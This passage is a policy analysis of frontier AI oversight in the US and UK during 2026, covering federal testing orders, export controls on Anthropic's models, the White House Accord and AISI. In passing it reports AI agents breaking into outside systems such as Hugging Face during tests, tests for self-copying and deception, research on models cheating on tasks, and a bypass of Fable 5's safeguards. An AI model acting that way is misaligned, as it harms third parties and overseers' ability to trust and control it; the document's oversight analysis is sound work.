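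This is much better access than outside researchers usually get, and a count of 40 suggests it was routine. But CAISI gave no results and no example of a developer changing or delaying a model because of a test. It described the outcome it hoped for as "voluntary product improvements".

### The draft that Trump refused to sign

The White House negotiated with AI companies over an executive order on testing. The draft would have let developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it. Trump was due to sign the order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the event hours beforehand and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. Politico published the seven-page text the next day, according to PPC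 Land (2026).

People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who had co-signed the Action Plan as Trump's AI adviser, had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Musk denied this and said Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. The draft order did not require companies to take part and created no licensing regime.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences from the earlier text: the agencies must also consult the Secretary of Commerce, and the government's maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

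### How the June order works

Executive Order 14409 appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government computers, but in section 3 Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a process for frontier models:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
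2. A developer that wants to know whether its model qualifies asks the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the company.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

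The federal testing period of up to 30 days comes before the release to partners. O'Brien wrongly reported that it comes before the public release. If a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, it could give federal testers access from 1 September at the earliest, or for only the last two days of September. The banks and power companies would then use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The order sets no minimum wait before the public release.

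The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that might evade its developer's control, would not count as covered unless it was also highly capable at hacking. CAISI could still test for these other dangers under its separate agreements. The order also sets no standard that a covered model must meet before release, so the officials who designed the scheme had no instructions on what to do with a bad result.

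Developers can refuse to take part, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. Trump also specified that section 3 does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In a social media post that O'Brien quotes, the White House said that it was not overseeing all new models and that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. However, section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

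Critics objected more to the order's vagueness than to its aims. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order does not define "trusted partners" and that a developer cannot check a classified benchmark for itself. They said any company whose model has significant cyber skills should therefore expect to have to approach the government. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called the order a step in the right direction. But he told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", and that the government could use that discretion against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

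### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced two commercial models off the market. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which it built on the more powerful Mythos 5 and fitted with safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests. On 12 June it received a directive that barred any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the ban applied inside and outside the United States, even to its own foreign employees, and that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

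The department used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Sharing such technology with a foreigner in the United States can also count as an export. The controls did not bar Americans from using the models, but hundreds of millions of people still lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific reason, but it understood from conversations with officials that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, wrote that the directive reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report, and that the White House worried about Chinese access. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Nearly everything known about the evidence comes from Anthropic,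 which had reason to play it down, so outsiders could not tell whether the danger justified the directive.

American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had taken part in voluntary testing of Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The American government still intervened after release, apparently because of information from another company. Either the testers had missed something important or officials disagreed about how much it mattered.

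Reactions were mostly hostile. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the government's action as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about security, but he found the result "cartoonish" either way. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to the company, arguing that it had advertised its product as something close to a weapon and that a government had eventually believed it.

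Anthropic did not dispute that the state should be able to stop a dangerous release. It wanted Congress to pass a law creating that power, with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It objected that a narrow flaw did not justify a recall, because that standard would force every developer to stop releasing new models.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that his letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a post on X in which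 Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to a letter that Reuters had seen (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company failed to keep these promises or circumstances changed. No other American company had these obligations, and Anthropic had accepted them while its best products were off the market.

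The dispute showed that the government can have a great deal of power over AI companies even when testing is voluntary. The Commerce Department needed no new law, and Anthropic shut the models down the same evening. But export controls are poorly suited to preventing catastrophe because they restrict users by nationality. If a developer found a way to serve only citizens, the controls would not stop a dangerous American from using its models. They also give other developers no published standard to work towards.

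The threat of controls may have made other companies more willing to cooperate. By the end of June OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite "optimal". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Later that month Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. OpenAI had supported voluntary vetting in May and might have agreed anyway, but after 12 June no developer could be confident that it could refuse such a request without consequences.

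### The framework that nobody outside could read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but decided not to publish it, although The Next Web reported that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document and had to work largely from memory.

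Its contents are known only through unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and limits use by the company's own employees. Without the limit on employee use, a developer could put a model to work internally while the government was still deciding how dangerous it was.

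The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some smaller developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

The framework drew opposite criticisms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, saw a "de facto licensing regime" developing and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Both criticisms have some merit, because a company may formally decline but cannot know how officials with the power to impose export controls will respond if it refuses.

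The version of the framework that companies saw in August also had no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Such harm had occurred in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As late as September, developers did not know which officials would review their models. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies that they would know when they were making one.

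## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). The White House released the one-page agreement eight weeks after officials showed a few companies their unpublished testing framework. Under the accord, the companies would instead check themselves, with help from auditors they hired. On the day of the signing, Trump also told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".

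The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, and Basu described it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to those failures.

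Several other technology leaders attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and executives from Palantir and the chipmaker AMD. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed the White House pledges of 2023, and Microsoft had agreed in May to let federal staff test its models. Of the accord's six signatories, only xAI had not made the 2023 pledges, but it had signed the Seoul commitments a year later.

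### The four layers

The signatories began from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in a way that builds trust with customers and the public. They then set out four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
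2. **An internal team.** Staff with the necessary authority make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

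Suppose a company decides that a model in training must not reach the open internet. Its engineers block the connection and set an alarm for attempts to get around the block. The internal team tests both, and the outside auditor then tests them again. Either test could catch a fault that the engineers missed. The auditor reports any fault it finds to the directors, who make sure that managers repair it.

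But the internal team and the auditor check only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the controls a company chooses may be inadequate. If a company blocked most internet traffic but chose to leave one service open, an auditor could truthfully report that the block worked, even though the model could still escape through that service. Financial auditors usually check whether a control is well designed as well as whether it works. An AI auditor could do the same, but the signatories did not promise that it would.

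The accord partly addresses the risk of losing control of AI, which the administration's 2025 Action Plan had left out of its list of security risks. The signatories directly addressed models that hack into systems without permission, which had been the problem that summer. They also promised to monitor "alignment", which usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer wants. Depending on how each company interprets the word, this may or may not include checking whether a model deceives its testers or sabotages safety research.

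News outlets differed on how firm the wording was. The Tribune wrote that the document "mandates" the layers, while Hindustan Times used the weaker "should" for some of them. Mascellino (2026) called the accord voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The firmest language comes at the end, where the signatories say each of their companies is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. They add that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but give no date or condition.

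### What the signatories left out

In the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

| Left out | What could happen as a result |
|---|---|
| A common standard | Two companies could both pass their audits with safeguards of very different strength |
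| Rules for choosing the auditor | A company could choose, pay and replace its own auditor, and limit what the auditor examines |
| Publication of findings | Directors could receive an alarming report that neither the public nor the government sees |
| Penalties | A company that skipped a layer would risk its reputation but no fine |
| An enforcer | No official would have the duty to check compliance or the power to demand it |

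The layers resemble the system for checking the accounts of companies on the US stock market, where managers run controls, an outside firm audits the company, and independent directors oversee the auditor. But in that system accountants work to common standards, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress also created a board to inspect and discipline audit firms. The AI companies adopted the parts of this system that a company can run or buy for itself, but not the parts that let outsiders judge the result.

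The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments on the most dangerous models, because it sets no risk thresholds and includes no promise to stop developing or deploying them. The signatories promised to find problems and fix them promptly, but not to withdraw a model in the meantime. If an auditor reported that a company's safeguards against biological weapons had failed, the company could keep selling the model while it fixed them. The accord also does not specifically mention protecting model weights from theft, the area in which companies had scored lowest under the 2023 pledges.

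It improves on both earlier pledges in one respect, because an outsider examines whether the company's own safeguards are working. Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 pledges using only published documents. A capable auditor with access to logs and staff could learn much more, though the public would benefit only indirectly if the findings stayed with the board.

Existing law might also make the accord partly enforceable. US consumer law forbids companies from misleading their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case against a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. The FTC would find it much harder to pursue a company that said nothing about its audits.

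### The case for the accord and the objections

The administration defended the accord as cooperation in place of regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised that approach at the event. Hindustan Times reported that Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and had said earlier in the day that the country should not "stifle" the technology with restrictions. This position reflected the administration's view of AI as an economic and strategic contest, particularly with China.

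The companies' promise makes it harder to object to a law as too expensive. They wrote that they would carry out these controls and audits even if nobody required them. If so, a law requiring the same four layers would add little to the six signatories' costs, and it would also apply to Microsoft, Amazon and any newcomer. A better argument against a law is that testing methods soon go out of date, and companies that meet regularly can revise a standard faster than Congress can. That is mainly a reason to keep technical details out of the statute, since Congress could require the audit and leave the method to a regulator.

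In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence in the technology because the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to several layers of review. That description leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Zuckerberg also treats the commitment as grounds for confidence before anyone has seen an audit. Huang argued that safety is "how trust is earned", which fairly explains why a company would want to avoid a public failure, but is less convincing for dangers that customers cannot see or that fall mainly on non-customers.

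The accord's backers differed over how much it had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei, who had called for the whole industry to slow down, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for standards across the industry.

According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger, so an internal team of the kind in the second layer would not have been enough by itself. The board committee might have helped, because it gives such a team a way to reach directors when managers ignore a warning. How much it helps depends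 on the directors, and a founder who holds most of the votes can replace them.

In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring also questioned how much was new, noting that many developers already had internal safety teams and that President Biden had brokered similar voluntary pledges in 2023, when models were much less powerful. To them, the White House appeared to have reversed direction since Trump's June order on voluntary testing. But the two policies can coexist, because federal testers examine a model while the accord's auditors examine a company's controls. The more serious problem is that nothing in the four layers requires an auditor to tell the government what it finds.

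The promise to set standards together also carries a legal risk. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A shared method for testing safeguards is probably easier to defend in court than a shared decision to delay products, but the delay could do more to reduce catastrophic risk. Unless Congress or a regulator protects them, companies worried about such lawsuits have a reason to keep their common standards modest.

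### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing Trump said that he was considering a committee of about ten people to oversee AI. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force with four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office

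None of the four officials comes from the Commerce Department, although it houses CAISI and imposed the export controls on Anthropic in June. The four have experience in intelligence, defence and consumer protection, but the staff who know most about testing these models work elsewhere.

Trump told the force to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in super intelligence. It must also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, and report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring's account of the force describes no power to inspect a developer, impose a fine or stop a release.

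Its leaders do have powers in their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC can investigate companies, and Crowell & Moring lists it among the many bodies, including state attorneys general and congressional committees, that were examining alleged harms from AI more and more aggressively. Such investigations can punish a company for what it has already done, but they are less useful for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release, because investigators usually begin after someone has complained or been harmed.

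### The milestones of December 2026

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. CNA lists the dates the White House announced afterwards. SpaceX appears there in place of xAI, for which Musk had signed.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
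| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check. Outsiders can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor, and a company without one will find it hard to claim otherwise. The administration also followed up within ten weeks of the signing, whereas nobody in government monitored the 2023 pledges. However, deadlines do not guarantee results, as the missing Seoul frameworks showed.

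Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will examine. This could work well if the auditor uses January to tell the company where its draft standards are weak. But the auditor could also have little to do at first except help write the standards, which would make it less independent when it later checks whether the company follows them.

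Directors may not learn much from the board's first review either. If the committee meets on 31 January, the company may have adopted its minimum standards only that day, leaving the auditor no time to see them in operation. Directors could confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and written standards. They would need a later audit to judge whether the safeguards work, and the White House announced no date for one.

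The White House's phrase, as CNA quotes it, was "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which is more naturally read as letting each company write its own standards. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, described a commitment to "minimum standards for AI oversight", which sounds like a set of rules for the whole industry. If the six companies each write their own, each can decide how much its auditor can find wrong, and auditors will have no common minimum for comparing Google with Meta.

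In the White House statement, officials and companies also repeated the government's own assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Federal agencies thus still assess some dangers to the country, even though the companies manage the models that may cause them.

### Bills in Congress and the fight over state laws

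A law could supply what the accord lacks, and members of Congress proposed several. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board, but opponents blocked it. *Congress and bureaucrats try to catch up AI, with predictable results* (Millard, 2026) reports that pressure for legislation grew during the autumn, after months of disclosures about models exceeding their limits in tests.

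The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the accord in content. Crowell & Moring write that it includes many of the accord's principles, among them internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation by third parties. The bill would require companies to follow them by law. The accord could help the bill, because six companies have already said publicly that such controls are critical. It could also hurt the bill by letting opponents argue that the companies are adopting these controls without a law.

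The bill's sponsors first wrote it as a ceiling, which would stop states from demanding more than the federal rules, and later revised it into a floor, which states may exceed. The change matters because some states have gone further than the federal government. Illinois, for example, requires safety audits. If Congress passed a ceiling with a weaker audit rule, developers could ignore the stricter Illinois one, whereas under a floor they would have to meet both. A floor therefore protects against a weak federal law, but it also leaves in place the differing state rules that companies and the White House object to.

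In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was working on a different bill, the Great American AI Act, based on a discussion draft he had released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that the draft would create a federal framework and override certain state laws for three years. States could not pass laws aimed at the development of AI models but could still regulate how people use them.

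The line between use and development matters greatly for catastrophic risk, because the draft would displace state laws that make developers assess whether their models could help someone build a weapon. Those laws concern development, whereas state laws on deceptive chatbots or automated hiring concern use and would probably survive. If the federal framework imposed strong duties, developers would face one set of rules instead of several, but if its duties were weak, the government would again rely mainly on the companies' voluntary promises for at least three years.

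The nation's governors proposed a similar division of work with more outside checking. On 22 November the National Governors Association issued principles from its AI council, led by Democrat Wes Moore of Maryland and Republican Mike Braun of Indiana. According to a post reproduced by Townhall, the federal government would oversee national risks from developing advanced AI, while states would continue to protect workers, consumers and children. The council also called for independent evaluations or audits of frontier models and for reports of serious safety incidents. The governors warned Congress against overreach and said they would judge any attempt at preemption by the association's existing principles on federalism.

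Another post in the same article says four governors admitted that government does not understand AI well enough to regulate it. Their conclusion differed from the common one that safety should therefore be left to the companies. There is some reason for their view, since an official can require an independent audit or read an accident report without knowing how to build a model. The official does need enough expertise, or expert help, to recognise a poor audit.

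Trump has also said he would withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration judged to be holding back American dominance, according to Townhall, which cites Reuters. The threat could discourage a state from passing a law even if Congress never overrides it, though the state would have to weigh the lost money against the danger it wants to prevent.

Obernolte said in late November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan measure before the end of the year. Major parts of the package had cleared their committees and were awaiting action on the House floor. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the Congress elected on 3 November takes office, lapses, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it to members who may have different priorities. If the outgoing Congress votes on state AI laws, it will do so before the accord's minimum standards and first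 board reviews are due, and so without knowing whether the companies have kept those promises.

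## United Kingdom: a state testing institute without a frontier AI law

British ministers acknowledged the danger of uncontrollable AI in 2021, and in 2023 the government founded a public institute to test frontier models. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. But no British law requires developers to give the institute access to their models or to act on its findings.

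### Official texts since 2021

In its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, the UK government said it took seriously the risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that can do most of what people can do but does not pursue the goals its makers intended. Civil servants in the Office for AI would coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, and the government would follow progress in the field more closely. The strategy gave developers no role beyond building their systems responsibly.

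In its March 2023 white paper, the government decided against a new AI regulator or law. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles in their own fields. A Commons committee's *Governance of AI* (2024) lists these as safety, security and robustness; transparency; fairness; accountability; and a way to contest decisions and get redress. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, ministers wanted to stay flexible and encourage innovation.

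Relying on existing regulators suits many AI products. A medical regulator can judge an AI tool that reads scans because it already knows what makes a diagnostic device safe and has power over the companies that sell them. A frontier model that can help someone make a pathogen does not fit neatly within any regulator's field. It can also do harm before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

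In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI. It said it would consider binding duties for the most capable models if it was not confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. It also wanted to limit the harm to innovation and competition.

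Labour won the election that July and seemed ready to act. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out a government's planned laws, included a promise to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* summarises press reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the testing institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Making the commitments binding would have moved Britain from self-management to co-regulation.

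The promised bill never appeared. In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Technology secretary Peter Kyle's statement to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*, presented it as a way to grow the economy and rebuild public services. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness objected that the plan contained little on reducing risk and that the bill would cover only "tomorrow's models, not today's". The second objection is fair for chatbots already in use, but less so for catastrophic risk, where the next model is usually the main worry.

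According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, by June 2025 the government had postponed the narrow bill that would have required companies to submit models for testing, because it wanted to align itself with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle planned a broader bill for the next session of Parliament, which would also deal with copyright. In March 2026 *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, noted that 20 months had passed since the original promise without a bill or consultation. The government's 7 September 2026 update on AI listed no frontier AI bill.

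### What the AI Security Institute does

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and set out its purpose in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers said in a statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that it would concentrate on dangers with security implications rather than on bias or freedom of speech. These dangers included the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

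AISI also tests for behaviour that could lead to loss of control. A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that AISI examined frontier models against "clear red lines", including the ability to copy themselves and to deceive, and had run more than 30 such tests in about two months (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If AISI finds that a model has crossed a red line, the developer still decides what to do.

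The institute publishes some of its research, including work on cheating, which it defines as a model doing something outside its assigned task or something the task's rules explicitly forbid. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports AISI's finding that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models grow more capable, particularly in cybersecurity. Developers need this research as much as governments do, because a company that relies on its own tests to judge a model has to know when the model is cheating on them.

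AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The larger budget helps AISI hire people who understand frontier models, which most regulators struggle to do. Parliament has had some trouble getting access to these staff. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that he had then offered a date when the committee's members were unavailable.

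### Access by agreement

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. By the following spring, the institute had been unable to get some of them before release, according to Politico reports cited by Computer Weekly. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the Commons science committee urged the next government to name publicly any developer that withheld a model. The committee apparently thought embarrassment was the strongest penalty available under a voluntary agreement.

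Access to models then improved without a law. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave AISI early access.

The US government, as well as developers, can withdraw AISI's access to frontier models. In October Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing these models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* explains that the Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing them. The tests restarted after British officials worked with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national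 defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A British law might stop a company from choosing to withhold a model, but it would not release the company from an American order to withhold one.

Even when AISI gets access to a model, its findings don't have to affect the release. AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, but Anthropic decided to release the model, the US government decided to force it off the market, and British officials had no power to prevent either.

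*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls AISI's work invaluable but points out that AISI is "not a regulator". It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The lack of guaranteed action matters most for catastrophic risk, because the developer's opinion prevails in such a disagreement.

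The table shows how the tasks of managing risk were divided under British law and policy in November 2026.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Naming risks | Ministers, the security services, AISI and developers |
| Setting thresholds | Developers |
| Testing | Developers, and AISI where it has access |
| Applying safeguards | Developers |
| Deciding on release | Developers |
| Reporting incidents | Developers, with no duty specific to frontier AI |
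| Checking compliance | No public body with power to demand evidence about a frontier model's safety |

### The government's reasons for waiting

Narayan gave the main argument in a written answer in February 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Because AI is a general-purpose technology, the government believes "the vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use. That is a good argument against a single set of rules for every spreadsheet assistant and medical scanner, but it has little bearing on the small minority of frontier models, for which the government had promised separate rules in 2024.

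Ministers also wanted Britain to attract investment, and a requirement that American companies disliked could have sent that investment elsewhere. This concern was understandable for a country that builds few frontier models of its own, but it gives the companies a good deal of influence over the rules, and it would be a reason for delay in any year.

By August 2026 Narayan was saying that the government cared about effective safety, whatever the mechanism, and would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. This condition resembles the one from February 2024. It is reasonable in principle, but nobody can easily tell when it has been met. Developers withheld models from AISI in 2024, American officials blocked its access in 2026, and agents from two companies broke into outside systems that summer. A minister could treat any of these as proof that voluntary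 arrangements had failed, or as a problem that the next agreement would fix.

Britain's limited reach is a stronger reason for caution, since companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Parliament could ban a dangerous model from the British market, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. A duty to share test results and report incidents would be more useful, because the information would help British defenders wherever the attacker was. Companies that want British customers would have some reason to comply, although they might delay releasing a product in Britain if the duty were expensive.

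Compelling companies to give AISI access might also reduce their goodwill towards it. A company that now gives AISI's testers more than any law would require could start to provide only the legal minimum. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring basic access and leaving deeper cooperation voluntary.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights and its case for a law

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and the right to challenge automated decisions, but its criticism of the legal framework applies to catastrophic risk too.

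British laws that could cover AI mostly apply when somebody deploys a system, so responsibility falls more on the user than on the designer. Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* summarises the committee's further objection that regulators cannot test systems before release or block those that pose unacceptable risks, while AISI has no statutory power. If a model could contribute to mass death, acting only once it is in use may be too late, and compensation would be of little value.

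The committee proposed classifying AI systems by risk, with heavier duties for riskier ones. Designers, developers and users would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable harm. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that developers of high-risk systems could need approval before release, a form of licensing, and that the new regulator could set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that the committee wanted the bill to prohibit some uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with the details to be decided after a public consultation.

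The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". It may well be right about privacy, where it has a statute and long experience enforcing it, but no British regulator is in a similar position on biological weapons or loss of control.

A bill as broad as the committee's would also take time to write, because it would have to cover recruitment software and facial recognition as well as frontier models. A short act that gave AISI a right of access and let ministers delay a release would address catastrophic risk sooner and more effectively. It would leave out most of the committee's other concerns, so the two groups of supporters want slightly different laws.

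The committee's chair, Labour MP Alex Sobel, had separately introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence the week before. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or get around human authorities. A developer might not know whether a model met this definition until after building it, so the ban would depend heavily on a second part of the bill, which would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build such a system.

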